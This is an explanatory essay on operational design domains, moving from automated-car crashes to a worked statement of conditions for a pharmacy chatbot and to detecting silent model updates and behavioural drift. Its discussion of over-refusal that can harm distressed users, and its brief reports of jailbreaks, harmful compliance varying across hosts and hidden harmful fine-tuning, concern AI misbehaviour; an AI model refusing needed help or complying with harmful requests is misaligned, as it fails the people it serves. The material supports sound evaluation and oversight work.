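A car that can measure rain can enforce a limit of 2 mm an hour, but not a limit of "fair weather", because no sensor reading corresponds to it. The switch-off point has to allow for measurement error, so if the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 mm an hour, the automated driving feature should switch off at a reading of 1.5 mm. Crash investigators can also compare a measurable limit with weather records.

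ASAM's OpenODD project aims to write ODDs in a format that software can process. A program could then check whether a recorded drive stayed inside the ODD, or measure how much of the ODD a set of tests covers. When a maker changes the ODD, the program could list the tests to add or remove. A road operator could warn a vehicle that its planned route would probably take it outside its ODD.

A formal language also forces the writer to decide whether conditions that the ODD doesn't mention are allowed, as in a permissive definition, or forbidden, as in a restrictive one. A restrictive definition is safer when the writer has forgotten something, but only if the vehicle can detect it.

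OpenODD can't supply attributes that are missing from the underlying list. ASAM cites the warning in PAS 1883 that no such list can ever be exhaustive. A program can at most check whether an ODD covers everything on a given list.

### Autopilot on roads it was not intended for

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck that was turning across a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph without braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), explains that the system was not built to detect crossing traffic.

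Tesla's owner's manual described in two ways where drivers should use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. One page recommended it for "highways and limited-access roads", and the next for freeways and highways that drivers enter and exit by ramps. The crash happened on US Highway 27A, which arguably fits the first description but not the second, because side roads cross it.

The car's software used a looser boundary than either. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph there. Tesla could have enforced a stricter limit, because the car already used GPS and map data to identify the type of road.

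Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed. It recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to develop a way to verify those safeguards.

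NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) quotes Tesla's objection that ODD limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". NHTSA answered that it had no plans to develop a verification method. In March 2019, another person died in a very similar Autopilot crash in Delray Beach, Florida. By 2021, the NTSB had rated the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable.

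Tesla's argument has some merit, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to supervise at all times and can see whether cars are crossing the road. But people are bad at supervising a machine that usually works, as the 25 seconds suggest. Tesla had also set limits in its own manual.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how often supervision failed. The agency reviewed 956 crashes that initially appeared to involve Autopilot and excluded 377 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or unclear evidence. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle, and 14 people died. Another 145 involved a loss of grip, for example on wet roads. Tesla's 2016 manual described Autopilot's cruise control as primarily for dry, straight roads.

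NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on driver attention with permissive operating limits. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls. NHTSA's figures don't separate crashes inside the intended conditions from those outside, so it's unclear from them how many crashes a strict limit on road type would have prevented.

### A work zone inside Ford's domain

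Ford does enforce a limit on roads. The hands-free mode of its Level 2 system, BlueCruise, works only on roads that Ford has approved. (The hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, so BlueCruise has two ODDs, one for each feature.)

In March 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a Philadelphia freeway at 72 mph, killing their drivers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the site as a work zone with narrowed lanes, limited shoulders and a speed limit of 45 mph, down from the usual 55. The curve of the road and the width of the lanes were still within the conditions that BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, is designed for. The system didn't respond to the roadworks by lowering its speed tolerance or requiring more attention from the driver.

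The NTSB praised Ford's restriction to approved roads but criticised the company for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits. It recommended that Ford consider the complexity of the traffic and road when setting speed tolerances. According to Shepardson, Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers in the crashes the NTSB investigated. The Philadelphia driver had also probably been using her phone, so a better ODD might not have prevented the crash. Still, a map of approved roads does not reliably show conditions that can change overnight, such as work zones.

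### Driverless cars in a blackout

Driverless cars have no supervisor in the driver's seat, but they may still need help from people elsewhere. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, but sometimes sent a request for confirmation first.

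Smart Cities Dive reported that the requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond. Some cars stayed where they were and added to the traffic jams. An eyewitness told Fortune (2025) that five cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power failures.

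Waymo had planned for a dark traffic light, but apparently not for so many at once. Suppose ten remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. If 800 cars each send one request every ten hours, the staff receive 80 an hour. If a blackout raises this to two requests per car per hour, they receive 1,600 an hour and a queue builds up. Testing one car at one dark light would not reveal this problem. An ODD for a fleet therefore needs to include the number of cars likely to need help at the same time.

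The blackout also shows that whether a stop is safe depends on conditions. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but several at a junction can block traffic, including emergency vehicles.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 taxis because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports several such cases in San Francisco and Phoenix. It was Waymo's second recall in two months, after one for driving through flooded roads, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. An ODD can easily exclude closed roads and floods on paper, but a car that doesn't recognise a closed road can't detect that it has left its ODD, so leaving it won't trigger a stop.

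### Criticisms of ODDs

Vague wording is the easiest fault to fix. Tesla could have replaced "highways" with "roads without crossings" and checked the map. Missing attributes are harder to fix because nobody knows what is missing until something goes wrong. ISO acknowledges that no practical operational design domain will cover everything that can happen on the road, so it asks for clear boundaries and fallback manoeuvres.

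Combinations of attributes are a problem even when the list is good, as they are in tests of language models. A car might cope with a narrow lane, darkness and a stationary vehicle separately but fail when it meets all three at once. Conditional statements can exclude a dangerous combination only if someone has thought of it.

Makers can also define the ODD to suit themselves. The York guidance suggests adding restrictions if a developer can't show that a vehicle is safe enough in the conditions it first chose. That is sensible if the car enforces the restrictions, but if they appear only in a manual, the maker can sell a car that works almost anywhere and blame the driver when it crashes outside the ODD. In 2021, the NTSB complained that NHTSA's voluntary guidance showed a willingness to "let manufacturers and operational entities define safety".

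A narrow ODD can also make a safety record look better than it should. If the traffic-jam feature switched off a second before each crash, the maker could record every crash as outside the ODD. A fair record would include crashes that happen shortly after the feature switches off and state how much of people's driving the ODD covers.

### How aviation defines the domain

Kaakai and colleagues propose a version for aircraft that contain machine-learning models. They define the domain through measurable parameters and then classify the data the model might receive, whereas car developers mostly work from scenarios. The parameters describe the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of the system, such as whether it must still work with a failed sensor. (ISO 34503 leaves the vehicle's internal condition to an annex.)

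Their example is a component that operates during take-off. Its domain is

$$0 \le \text{Mach} \le 0.4, \qquad -1{,}300 \le \text{altitude in feet} \le 15{,}000$$

where Mach is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. The component contains a machine-learning model with a smaller domain, which starts at 0 feet because there isn't enough data on take-offs below sea level. Between −1,300 and 0 feet, the rest of the component has to recognise that the model shouldn't be used and do something else. A developer can therefore admit a gap in the training data without shrinking the domain of the whole aircraft.

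The classification also helps to find mistakes in the domain:

- A heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Its data look like outliers, but if the designers meant to include cargo aircraft, the limit is wrong.
- "Novelty" data fall inside every stated range but should be outside the domain, because a parameter is missing. If nobody listed ice on the wings, for example, an icy take-off at Mach 0.3 would look normal.
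- "Inlier" data look normal because of an error. If an altitude of 20,000 feet reaches the model as 2,000, a range check will pass it.

In these terms, the Philadelphia work zone was close to novelty data for BlueCruise. The listed attributes were within their limits, but none made the system more cautious around work zones.

The take-off example is only an illustration, and it uses two parameters that aircraft already measure. Roadworks are much harder to reduce to a number. Kaakai and colleagues also warn that the car industry's guidance can't be applied to aircraft unchanged, partly because aviation regulators demand stricter assurance.

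Checking that conditions fall within a stated range isn't enough for a model that learned from data. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta describe guidance that calls for monitoring the environment during operation and checking whether it matches the training data. Suppose the take-off model's range extends to 15,000 feet, but only 1% of its training examples come from above 10,000 feet. A take-off at 12,000 feet would pass the range check, even though its training data included few examples like it.

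## Writing a statement of conditions for a language model

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed giving every kind of AI system an operational design domain (ODD), like that of an automated car. Assessing a risk means estimating how severe and how likely a harm is, and both depend on what people use the system for. A general-purpose model has so many uses that Khlaaf calls evaluating its risk "intractable" without an ODD. She notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

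Her ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or language, and assets such as data. An assessor checks each category for hazards. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses more cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represented those patients. She rates this hazard's severity as critical and its frequency as probable.

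These categories help identify hazards, but they don't set limits, such as a maximum conversation length, or specify what the system should do once it leaves its domain. Khlaaf also doesn't settle how to estimate the likelihood of a harm, and a prevalence claim depends mostly on that estimate. Her argument is weaker for claims about ability, because a model that can plan a cyberattack can do so no matter which shop uses it.

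### Later proposals

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, consider it "practically impossible" to describe all the possible inputs of a general-purpose model, but they think developers can do it for a single application. For an assistant that troubleshoots internet connections, for example, a cake recipe is clearly outside the domain.

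Most recent proposals concern agents, whose permitted actions are easier to list than permitted conversations. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, rules the agent must never break, applicable regulations, and degree of autonomy. Their example is a compliance agent that may report suspicious transactions but not approve loans. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* adds access rules and social context to the physical conditions of a driving ODD, so a care robot may have to stay out of a room during a clinical procedure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers specify a bounded mission for each agent.

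*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, gives the most complete version. Its Profile describes one deployed agent, including its model version, tools and credentials. It states how autonomous the agent is, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. It also labels whether each entry is based on a measurement, the running configuration, a signed document, a named owner's statement, or nothing. The overall assurance level is the lowest level among the four parts, so strong evidence about tools can't make up for weak evidence about the setting.

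### What carries over from driving

| Part of an ODD | Traffic-jam feature | Pharmacy assistant | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Rain | Turns, language, subject | Well, though there is no standard list |
| Permitted range | Up to 2 mm an hour | Up to 30 turns | Well, for anything software can count |
| Exclusion | Roadworks | Doses for children | Only if something enforces it |
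| Monitoring | Rain sensor | Turn counter, subject classifier | Partly, because classifiers misread people |
| Exit | Hand over or stop | Hand over or decline | Badly, because declining can do harm |

Even numerical ranges need care. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests long chats without documents, and short chats with long documents pasted in. A statement that permits 30 turns and 2,000 pasted words also permits both at once, which nobody tested. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid this by drawing the boundary around data points that engineers have already accepted as inside the domain. Each accepted point $i$ gives a new condition $x$ a score $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, which falls with distance, and the scores combine as

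$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition is inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a set threshold. A 30-turn chat with a 2,000-word letter would be far from every tested point and score close to 0. But the method works only with continuous numbers, so it can handle the number of turns and words but not subject or intent. A high score also shows only that a condition resembles accepted ones, not that the model behaves well there.

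### Conditions that software can't measure

The chain's software can count turns and tool calls exactly and read the temperature from its own requests. It can easily detect the language of a full sentence, but has more difficulty with a fragment such as "ibuprofen 600?". It can identify subject, intent and vulnerability less reliably, because it has to infer them from what the customer writes.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) treats such boundaries as probabilistic. An agent may act alone only if the conditions for acting probably hold, and the required probability rises with the harm the action could do. The agent has to ask at the boundary and escalate or abstain outside it.

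A system prompt that forbids other subjects doesn't reliably keep a model on topic. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) turned open models into 21 single-purpose assistants and sent them exam questions on unrelated subjects.

| Model | Off-topic questions refused, English | Off-topic questions refused, Chinese | Legitimate questions accepted, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
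| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.2% | 50.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 28.8% | 99.5% |

The paper reports that models missed 12.24% of these questions on average, but that figure matches the English average for just three of the larger models. The 12 models in its main comparison missed about 30%. Newer models may well do better, and Qwen's results show that the task is possible. Gemma's results suggest that checking an exclusion in only one language is risky.

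Vulnerability is harder still because it is rare and customers may not mention it. Suppose 500 of the pharmacy's 100,000 monthly chats come from people in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other chats. It would catch 450 crisis chats, miss 50, and wrongly flag 1,990 others. The pharmacy could catch more crisis chats by lowering the detector's threshold, but it would also hand over more ordinary ones.

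Customers in distress will use the chat even if the statement of conditions excludes them, so the chain should include them in its tests.

### Leaving the domain safely

Declining can be the wrong choice when a customer is suicidal, though advice on agents usually treats it as the cautious one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, favours an agent that abstains or asks for clarification over one that makes a confident error, which is good advice when the assistant is unsure about a dose. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to help with something harmful from refusing to engage with a person who needs help, and notes that suicide prevention emphasises sustained connection.

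In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use language models for mental health support, one person described feeling shame when a model wrote that it couldn't talk about something. Another found gentler refusals "distancing". Accounts like these can't show how often refusals do harm, but they are enough reason not to treat a refusal as the equivalent of a parked car. (Even parking isn't always safe, as Waymo's cars showed in the San Francisco blackout.)

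*PsychoSafe* (2026) offers a better template: a clear but supportive refusal, a brief step to calm or help the person, a referral, and a short supportive closing. The referral only works if someone answers, and at the rates above, the detector would send pharmacists about 80 chats a day, of which fewer than one in five would be real crises.

### A completed statement for the pharmacy assistant

Every figure in this statement is invented. The failure rates for the four kinds of chat come from the earlier example, in which 4% of long Spanish chats failed.

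| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 2% of chats in a month contain a harmful reply |
| Deployment | The chat window on the chain's website |
| Result | 1.25%, weighting four kinds of chat by their share of use |
| Grader | One fixed model and prompt; pharmacists checked 400 flagged and 600 unflagged replies |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, wrongful refusals, what customers do with the advice |
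| Approved by | The chief pharmacist |

The conditions follow. A dash means that the claim doesn't go beyond what the chain tested.

| Condition | Tested | Claimed | Evidence for going further | Outside | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One snapshot | Same | – | Any other snapshot | The provider announces changes; engineers log the version |
| System prompt | Details of 12 stores filled in | All 300 stores | Only address, hours and phone number differ; the 12 failure rates varied no more than chance would explain | Any other edit | Engineers compare logged and approved text |
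| Language | English, Spanish | Also messages that mix them | 8 of 600 mixed messages failed (1.3%) | Other languages | Language detector; a bilingual pharmacist reads a sample |
| Turns | 1, 10 and 30 | 1 to 30 | The same dosage questions failed 0.6%, 1.0% and 1.8% of the time | Turn 31 onwards | Chat software |
| Pasted text | Up to 2,000 words, in the first 10 turns | Same | – | Longer or later text, photos | Chat software |
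| Tools | Order look-up, up to five calls per question | Same | – | Refunds and all other tools | Engineers check permissions |
| Temperature | 0.7 | Same | – | Any other value | Engineers check requests |
| Safeguards | Provider's filters on | Same | – | Either filter off | The provider reports outages; chat software closes the window |
| Subject | Medicines on sale, orders, stores | Same | – | Diagnosis, doses for children, pets | Subject classifier; a pharmacist reads a sample |
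| Customers | Adults with routine questions | Anyone who opens the chat | 9 of 500 chats failed with simulated teenagers, pregnant customers and people in distress (1.8%) | Nobody | A pharmacist reads a sample, because the site can't verify who is typing |
| Mix of chats | 10% long and in Spanish | Up to 14% | If 8% of them failed, the overall rate would be 1.95% | More than 14% | Data team, monthly |

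The evidence for going beyond the tested values is better for store details than for the number of turns. For store details, there is a good reason to expect no effect, and a test found none. The argument about turns assumes that nothing unusual happens between 10 and 30 turns. If the software replaced old turns with a summary at turn 20, the chain should include tests just before and just after that point.

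The evidence on customers is the weakest. The 95% interval for 9 failures in 500 is about 1% to 3.4%, so the chain can't claim a rate below 2% for vulnerable customers as a group. It can only include them in a claim about all chats, and it should state this limit next to the claim.

The chain assumed that long Spanish chats make up 8% of the mix, the top of the 95% interval, rather than the measured 4%, and that the extra ones replace short English chats. With the measured 4%, it could have claimed a much wider range, but with less confidence.

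The statement also needs exits, and the chain has to test them like any other behaviour.

| Trigger | What the assistant does | Correct in 200 test chats |
|---|---|---|
| Another language | Gives the number of an interpreter line, in that language | 194 |
| Turn 31 | Offers a pharmacist, who receives the whole chat | 200 |
| Excluded subject | Explains the limit and says who can help | 187 |
| Possible overdose | Gives emergency and poison-control numbers at once, alerts a pharmacist and keeps replying | 196 |
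| Signs of distress | Responds supportively, gives a crisis line, alerts a pharmacist and keeps replying | 181 |

The exit at turn 31 never failed, because that turn is easy to detect, but the exit for distress failed in almost one test in ten. Before launch, the chain should read the 19 chats where it failed and find out whether the assistant didn't detect the distress or detected it and replied badly. The chain also needs a plan for times like 3 a.m., when no pharmacist is on duty.

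### Repairing two poor entries

| Entry | Poor version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "Supports all major languages" | English, Spanish and mixtures of the two, with test results for each. A detector checks every message and sends other languages to an interpreter line. |
| Customers | "Not intended for vulnerable people" | Anyone who opens the chat. 9 of 500 test chats with vulnerable customers failed. The assistant keeps replying and alerts a pharmacist. |

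Nobody could show that the first entry is false, because "major" has no fixed meaning. The chain fixes the entry by listing the languages it tested, attaching the results, and deciding how to handle people who use other languages. If it has no results for Portuguese, the chain leaves Portuguese out of the domain, even if the model seems fluent in it.

The poor entry on customers has the same fault as Tesla's advice on where to use Autosteer, since it states a limit that isn't enforced. The chain has to include these customers in the domain, test with them and report the result, even if it is worse than the chain would like. Adding a warning to the website wouldn't fix the fault.

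### Objections to declaring conditions

Many engineers doubt that a general-purpose model can have a bounded domain. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar problem with an electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor per wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design.

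But a developer can write a separate statement for each claim and each type of deployment. A statement about hacking ability would give the scaffold and the token budget, while one about harmful replies in the developer's own chat app would give the app's prompt and languages. The pharmacy could start from the closest statement and test only what differs. For platforms where staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues suggest stating a ceiling on what any of those agents can do. A single agent that exceeded the ceiling would disprove the claim, but staying under it wouldn't show that an agent does its work well.

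This reply works less well when there are many types of deployment. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance alone, without counting differences between customers and countries. A product like ChatGPT gets questions on all kinds of subjects, so a random sample of real conversations, like the one OpenAI replayed, probably describes its domain better than any list of permitted subjects.

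A developer could also use a narrow statement to shift blame to its customers. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent in shadow mode, alongside the real process. It missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, would be liable for a missed match. A vendor that excluded accented names in its small print would have been formally correct but of no use to a bank in Vietnam.

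Naming who checks each condition helps only if they can check it. The pharmacy can't see whether the provider has changed the model or switched off a filter, so the provider has to take responsibility for those rows. According to Hsu and colleagues, if people are supposed to approve an agent's actions, the logs should show them taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting what it proposes. If they approve everything by reflex, the agent has to get a higher autonomy rating in the Profile. *AI-GRACE* (2026) stresses that requesting a set of operating limits doesn't authorise anyone to use them. Deployment needs technical evidence, legal permission and an accountable person who accepts the remaining risk.

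None of this gives a small pharmacy chain much bargaining power. A large provider may refuse to take on any checks, and the chain may sign anyway. A statement would at least show which checks nobody had agreed to do, but contracts and the law decide who pays.

The last objection is that nobody will read the statement, since the pharmacy's already has 11 conditions and even the short form of Hsu and colleagues' Profile has ten required sections. Hsu and colleagues put the claim in a single sentence and keep the test records in a separate package for those who need them. Software can also check part of the statement. The chain could program its assistant not to start if the prompt, tools or temperature differ from the approved values, so nobody would have to remember those conditions.

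The rows most worth reading are those that software can't enforce, such as subject and customers. It is also unclear whether people would fill in such statements consistently. Hsu and colleagues have published worked examples but have not yet compiled Profiles for real deployments. They first want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.

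## Checking that the statement still holds after release

A statement of conditions describes a system as its owner tested it. Afterwards, the provider may change the model, the pharmacy chain from the earlier examples may edit its system prompt, and customers may start using the assistant differently. The chain has to notice these changes and decide which require new tests.

### Is it still the same system?

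Some model names are aliases, which a provider can move from one snapshot to another. OpenAI's *chat-latest* describes an alias for the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. Its list of snapshots contains only the alias itself, so customers can't keep using one version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records three updates to the alias between June and October 2026. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested an older alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

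A model name that looks like a fixed version can also be redirected to a different model. On 19 September 2026, DeepSeek redirected requests for deepseek-v4-flash to a newer model without notice. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that this spoiled one of the study's reruns. The model name returned with each reply had changed to "deepseek-flash", so a company that logged this field could have noticed the switch.

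Anthropic states in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI also changes systems without renaming them. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it fixed a bug in how the models processed images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

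Products built on a model can change even when the API doesn't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its coding products. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a length limit to the system prompt. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the length limit, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed it. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

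### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether outsiders can tell that a provider is serving the model it evaluated. They scored nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and safety reports. Scores ranged from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI) out of 37, with an average of 16.4. They also examined seven companies that host other developers' models.

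| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses version or date identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to fix the snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety report | 1 (partly) |
| Lets outsiders match an API reply to the evaluation of the model that wrote it | 0 |

The last row matters more than the average score, which also counts things like how much notice customers get before a model is retired. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't connect them to the dated snapshots the API offers, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic comes closest, but some of the dangerous-capability figures in its Opus 4.7 card are the highest results from several internal snapshots.

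The same model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, discloses how coarsely it rounds each model's weights. Another, Replicate, gives every deployment an identifier computed from its contents, so a tester can confirm that the same package is still running. Providing this check is harder for a commercial model with separate filters and routing, but Replicate's example shows that providers could offer more proof than they do.

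A single rater, either Abraham or Bucknall, did the scoring, but the study doesn't specify which. The other author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the providers independently. Both relied on public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means that outsiders can't verify something, and the provider may still keep good internal records.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly found that none of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) publicly documented the full link between evaluation and service. The researchers also ran four small probes. One looked at replies that steer users towards something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. The others compared DeepSeek V3 across endpoints, one deployment across languages, and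 repeated replies over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness.

Behaviour varied in these probes, but the researchers couldn't say why. A difference between two hosts could come from the weights, a hidden prompt, a filter or the serving software, and no public information showed which of these matched the evaluated system.

In June 2026, the single-author study *the name is not the model* sent 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through Google's API and through the routing service OpenRouter. A panel of 11 models judged 12% of the replies from Google's API harmful, compared with 57% of those from OpenRouter. Within twelve days, the OpenRouter rate fell to 19%, although the reported version stayed the same. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible and labelled the chats as training data, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users. They do show that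 a matching version name isn't enough to establish that an earlier result still holds.

### Rerunning a fixed set of items

Since the pharmacy can't inspect the provider's system, it has to test for changes from outside. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend rerunning a fixed set of items after every update, along with a fresh set. They measure drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes from version $t$ to the next:

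$$D = \Pr\bigl[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as answering, declining or handing the request over to a person. If the assistant used to recommend a safe dose and now recommends double, both replies are classed as "answered", so $D$ does not count the change. The pharmacy should count harmful answers as a separate outcome.

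Random variation between runs also changes outcomes. In the Gemini study, the first two runs on OpenRouter each had 57 compliant replies, but the outcome changed for 36 of the 100 requests. Reporting those changes as 36% drift would have been misleading.

To correct for this, the pharmacy can run the items twice on each version and subtract the average disagreement within a version:

$$D_{\text{excess}} = D_{\text{old,new}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{old,old}} + D_{\text{new,new}})$$

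Suppose it has 1,000 items.

| Runs compared | Items whose outcome changed |
|---|---|
| Old version, first and second run | 60 |
| New version, first and second run | 64 |
| Old version and new version | 95 |

Random variation accounts for about 62 of the 95 changes, which leaves 33, or 3.3% of the items. Treating the three counts as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 12 to 54 items, so the update probably changed something. The chain has to run the old version twice before the update, because it may lose access to it afterwards.

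This number mostly reflects large changes. An item that always passed and now always fails adds 1 to the expected count, while one whose chance of failing rises from 10% to 20% adds only 0.01. The pharmacy should also look at the direction of the changes. If 31 items went from safe to harmful and 12 went the other way, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The next step would be to read those 31 replies.

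*SafeStart* (2026) provides a real comparison of this kind. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A host can save computing power by using fewer, without changing the weights. One model tested normally uses eight. When plain harmful requests were rerun with no change to the model, one reply went from safe to harmful and one from harmful to safe. With four experts, eight replies became harmful and two became safe, which could still be chance. With two experts, 147 became harmful and four became safe.

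A small fixed set of questions can easily miss a moderate change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated the smallest change that his tests of two small open models would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, it was about 3 percentage points when the model gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the grader, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the grader.

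Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a change. He fine-tuned one model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, 2% of its answers to new medical questions were harmful. With reasoning off, 42% were. The fine-tuning was deliberate and much more extreme than a normal update. Still, if a provider or the pharmacy might lower the reasoning level, the fixed set should be run at both levels.

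Filling the set with past failures makes almost any update look like an improvement, because some of those failures happened by chance. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that even changing the date in a system prompt to another plausible date stopped up to 32% of previously reproduced jailbreaks from working. For safe prompts that the researchers hadn't selected by outcome, no plausible date significantly changed how often models refused. The pharmacy should include both items that passed and items that failed, and record the date with each run. It should also keep the grader and its prompt fixed, because Zhang found that rewording that prompt can change the measured rate.

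### What should trigger a new evaluation

Laws and codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability, or its refusals on a fixed test change significantly | Evaluate the model again in full |
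| Drift | Behaviour on a large set of prompts moves past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider edits a system prompt, filter, router or tool | Disclose the change within a set time |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because nobody has to measure behaviour first. It could also have caught the Claude Code problems earlier if it had required testing. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The pharmacy should similarly test every change to its own components, except those its statement already covers, such as a store's new phone number.

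To learn of changes on the provider's side, the pharmacy depends on disclosure or on measuring drift. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, offer a cheap way to detect such changes. They look for inputs where the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability, by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different replies. Even a tiny change to the system can shift this balance, so they sample these inputs again later and compare the results. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones with similar access, and they tried it on 131 endpoints. But it needs control over the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 don't allow. It also can't show whether a change made the model more harmful, so the pharmacy should rerun the fixed set whenever the method detects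 a change.

Triggers that fire too often waste resources. If the pharmacy checks five measures every week at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect 13 false alarms a year. Requiring a difference of three standard deviations would cut that to fewer than one, but would miss smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints with a threshold of 12 standard deviations above each endpoint's recent average.

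Staff who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. And if every filter update required a full evaluation, a provider might delay an urgent safety fix. It is better to start by rerunning the fixed test set, and do a full evaluation only if the results change meaningfully or the assistant gains a new tool or ability that the set doesn't cover. The provider can release urgent fixes first and run the tests immediately afterwards.

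Providers will probably resist binding triggers, which would raise their costs and expose them to more audits. They could also optimise for a known set of test prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use private ones. Skipping tests because the old version did well isn't safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible replies can't reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update.

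### When use leaves the stated range

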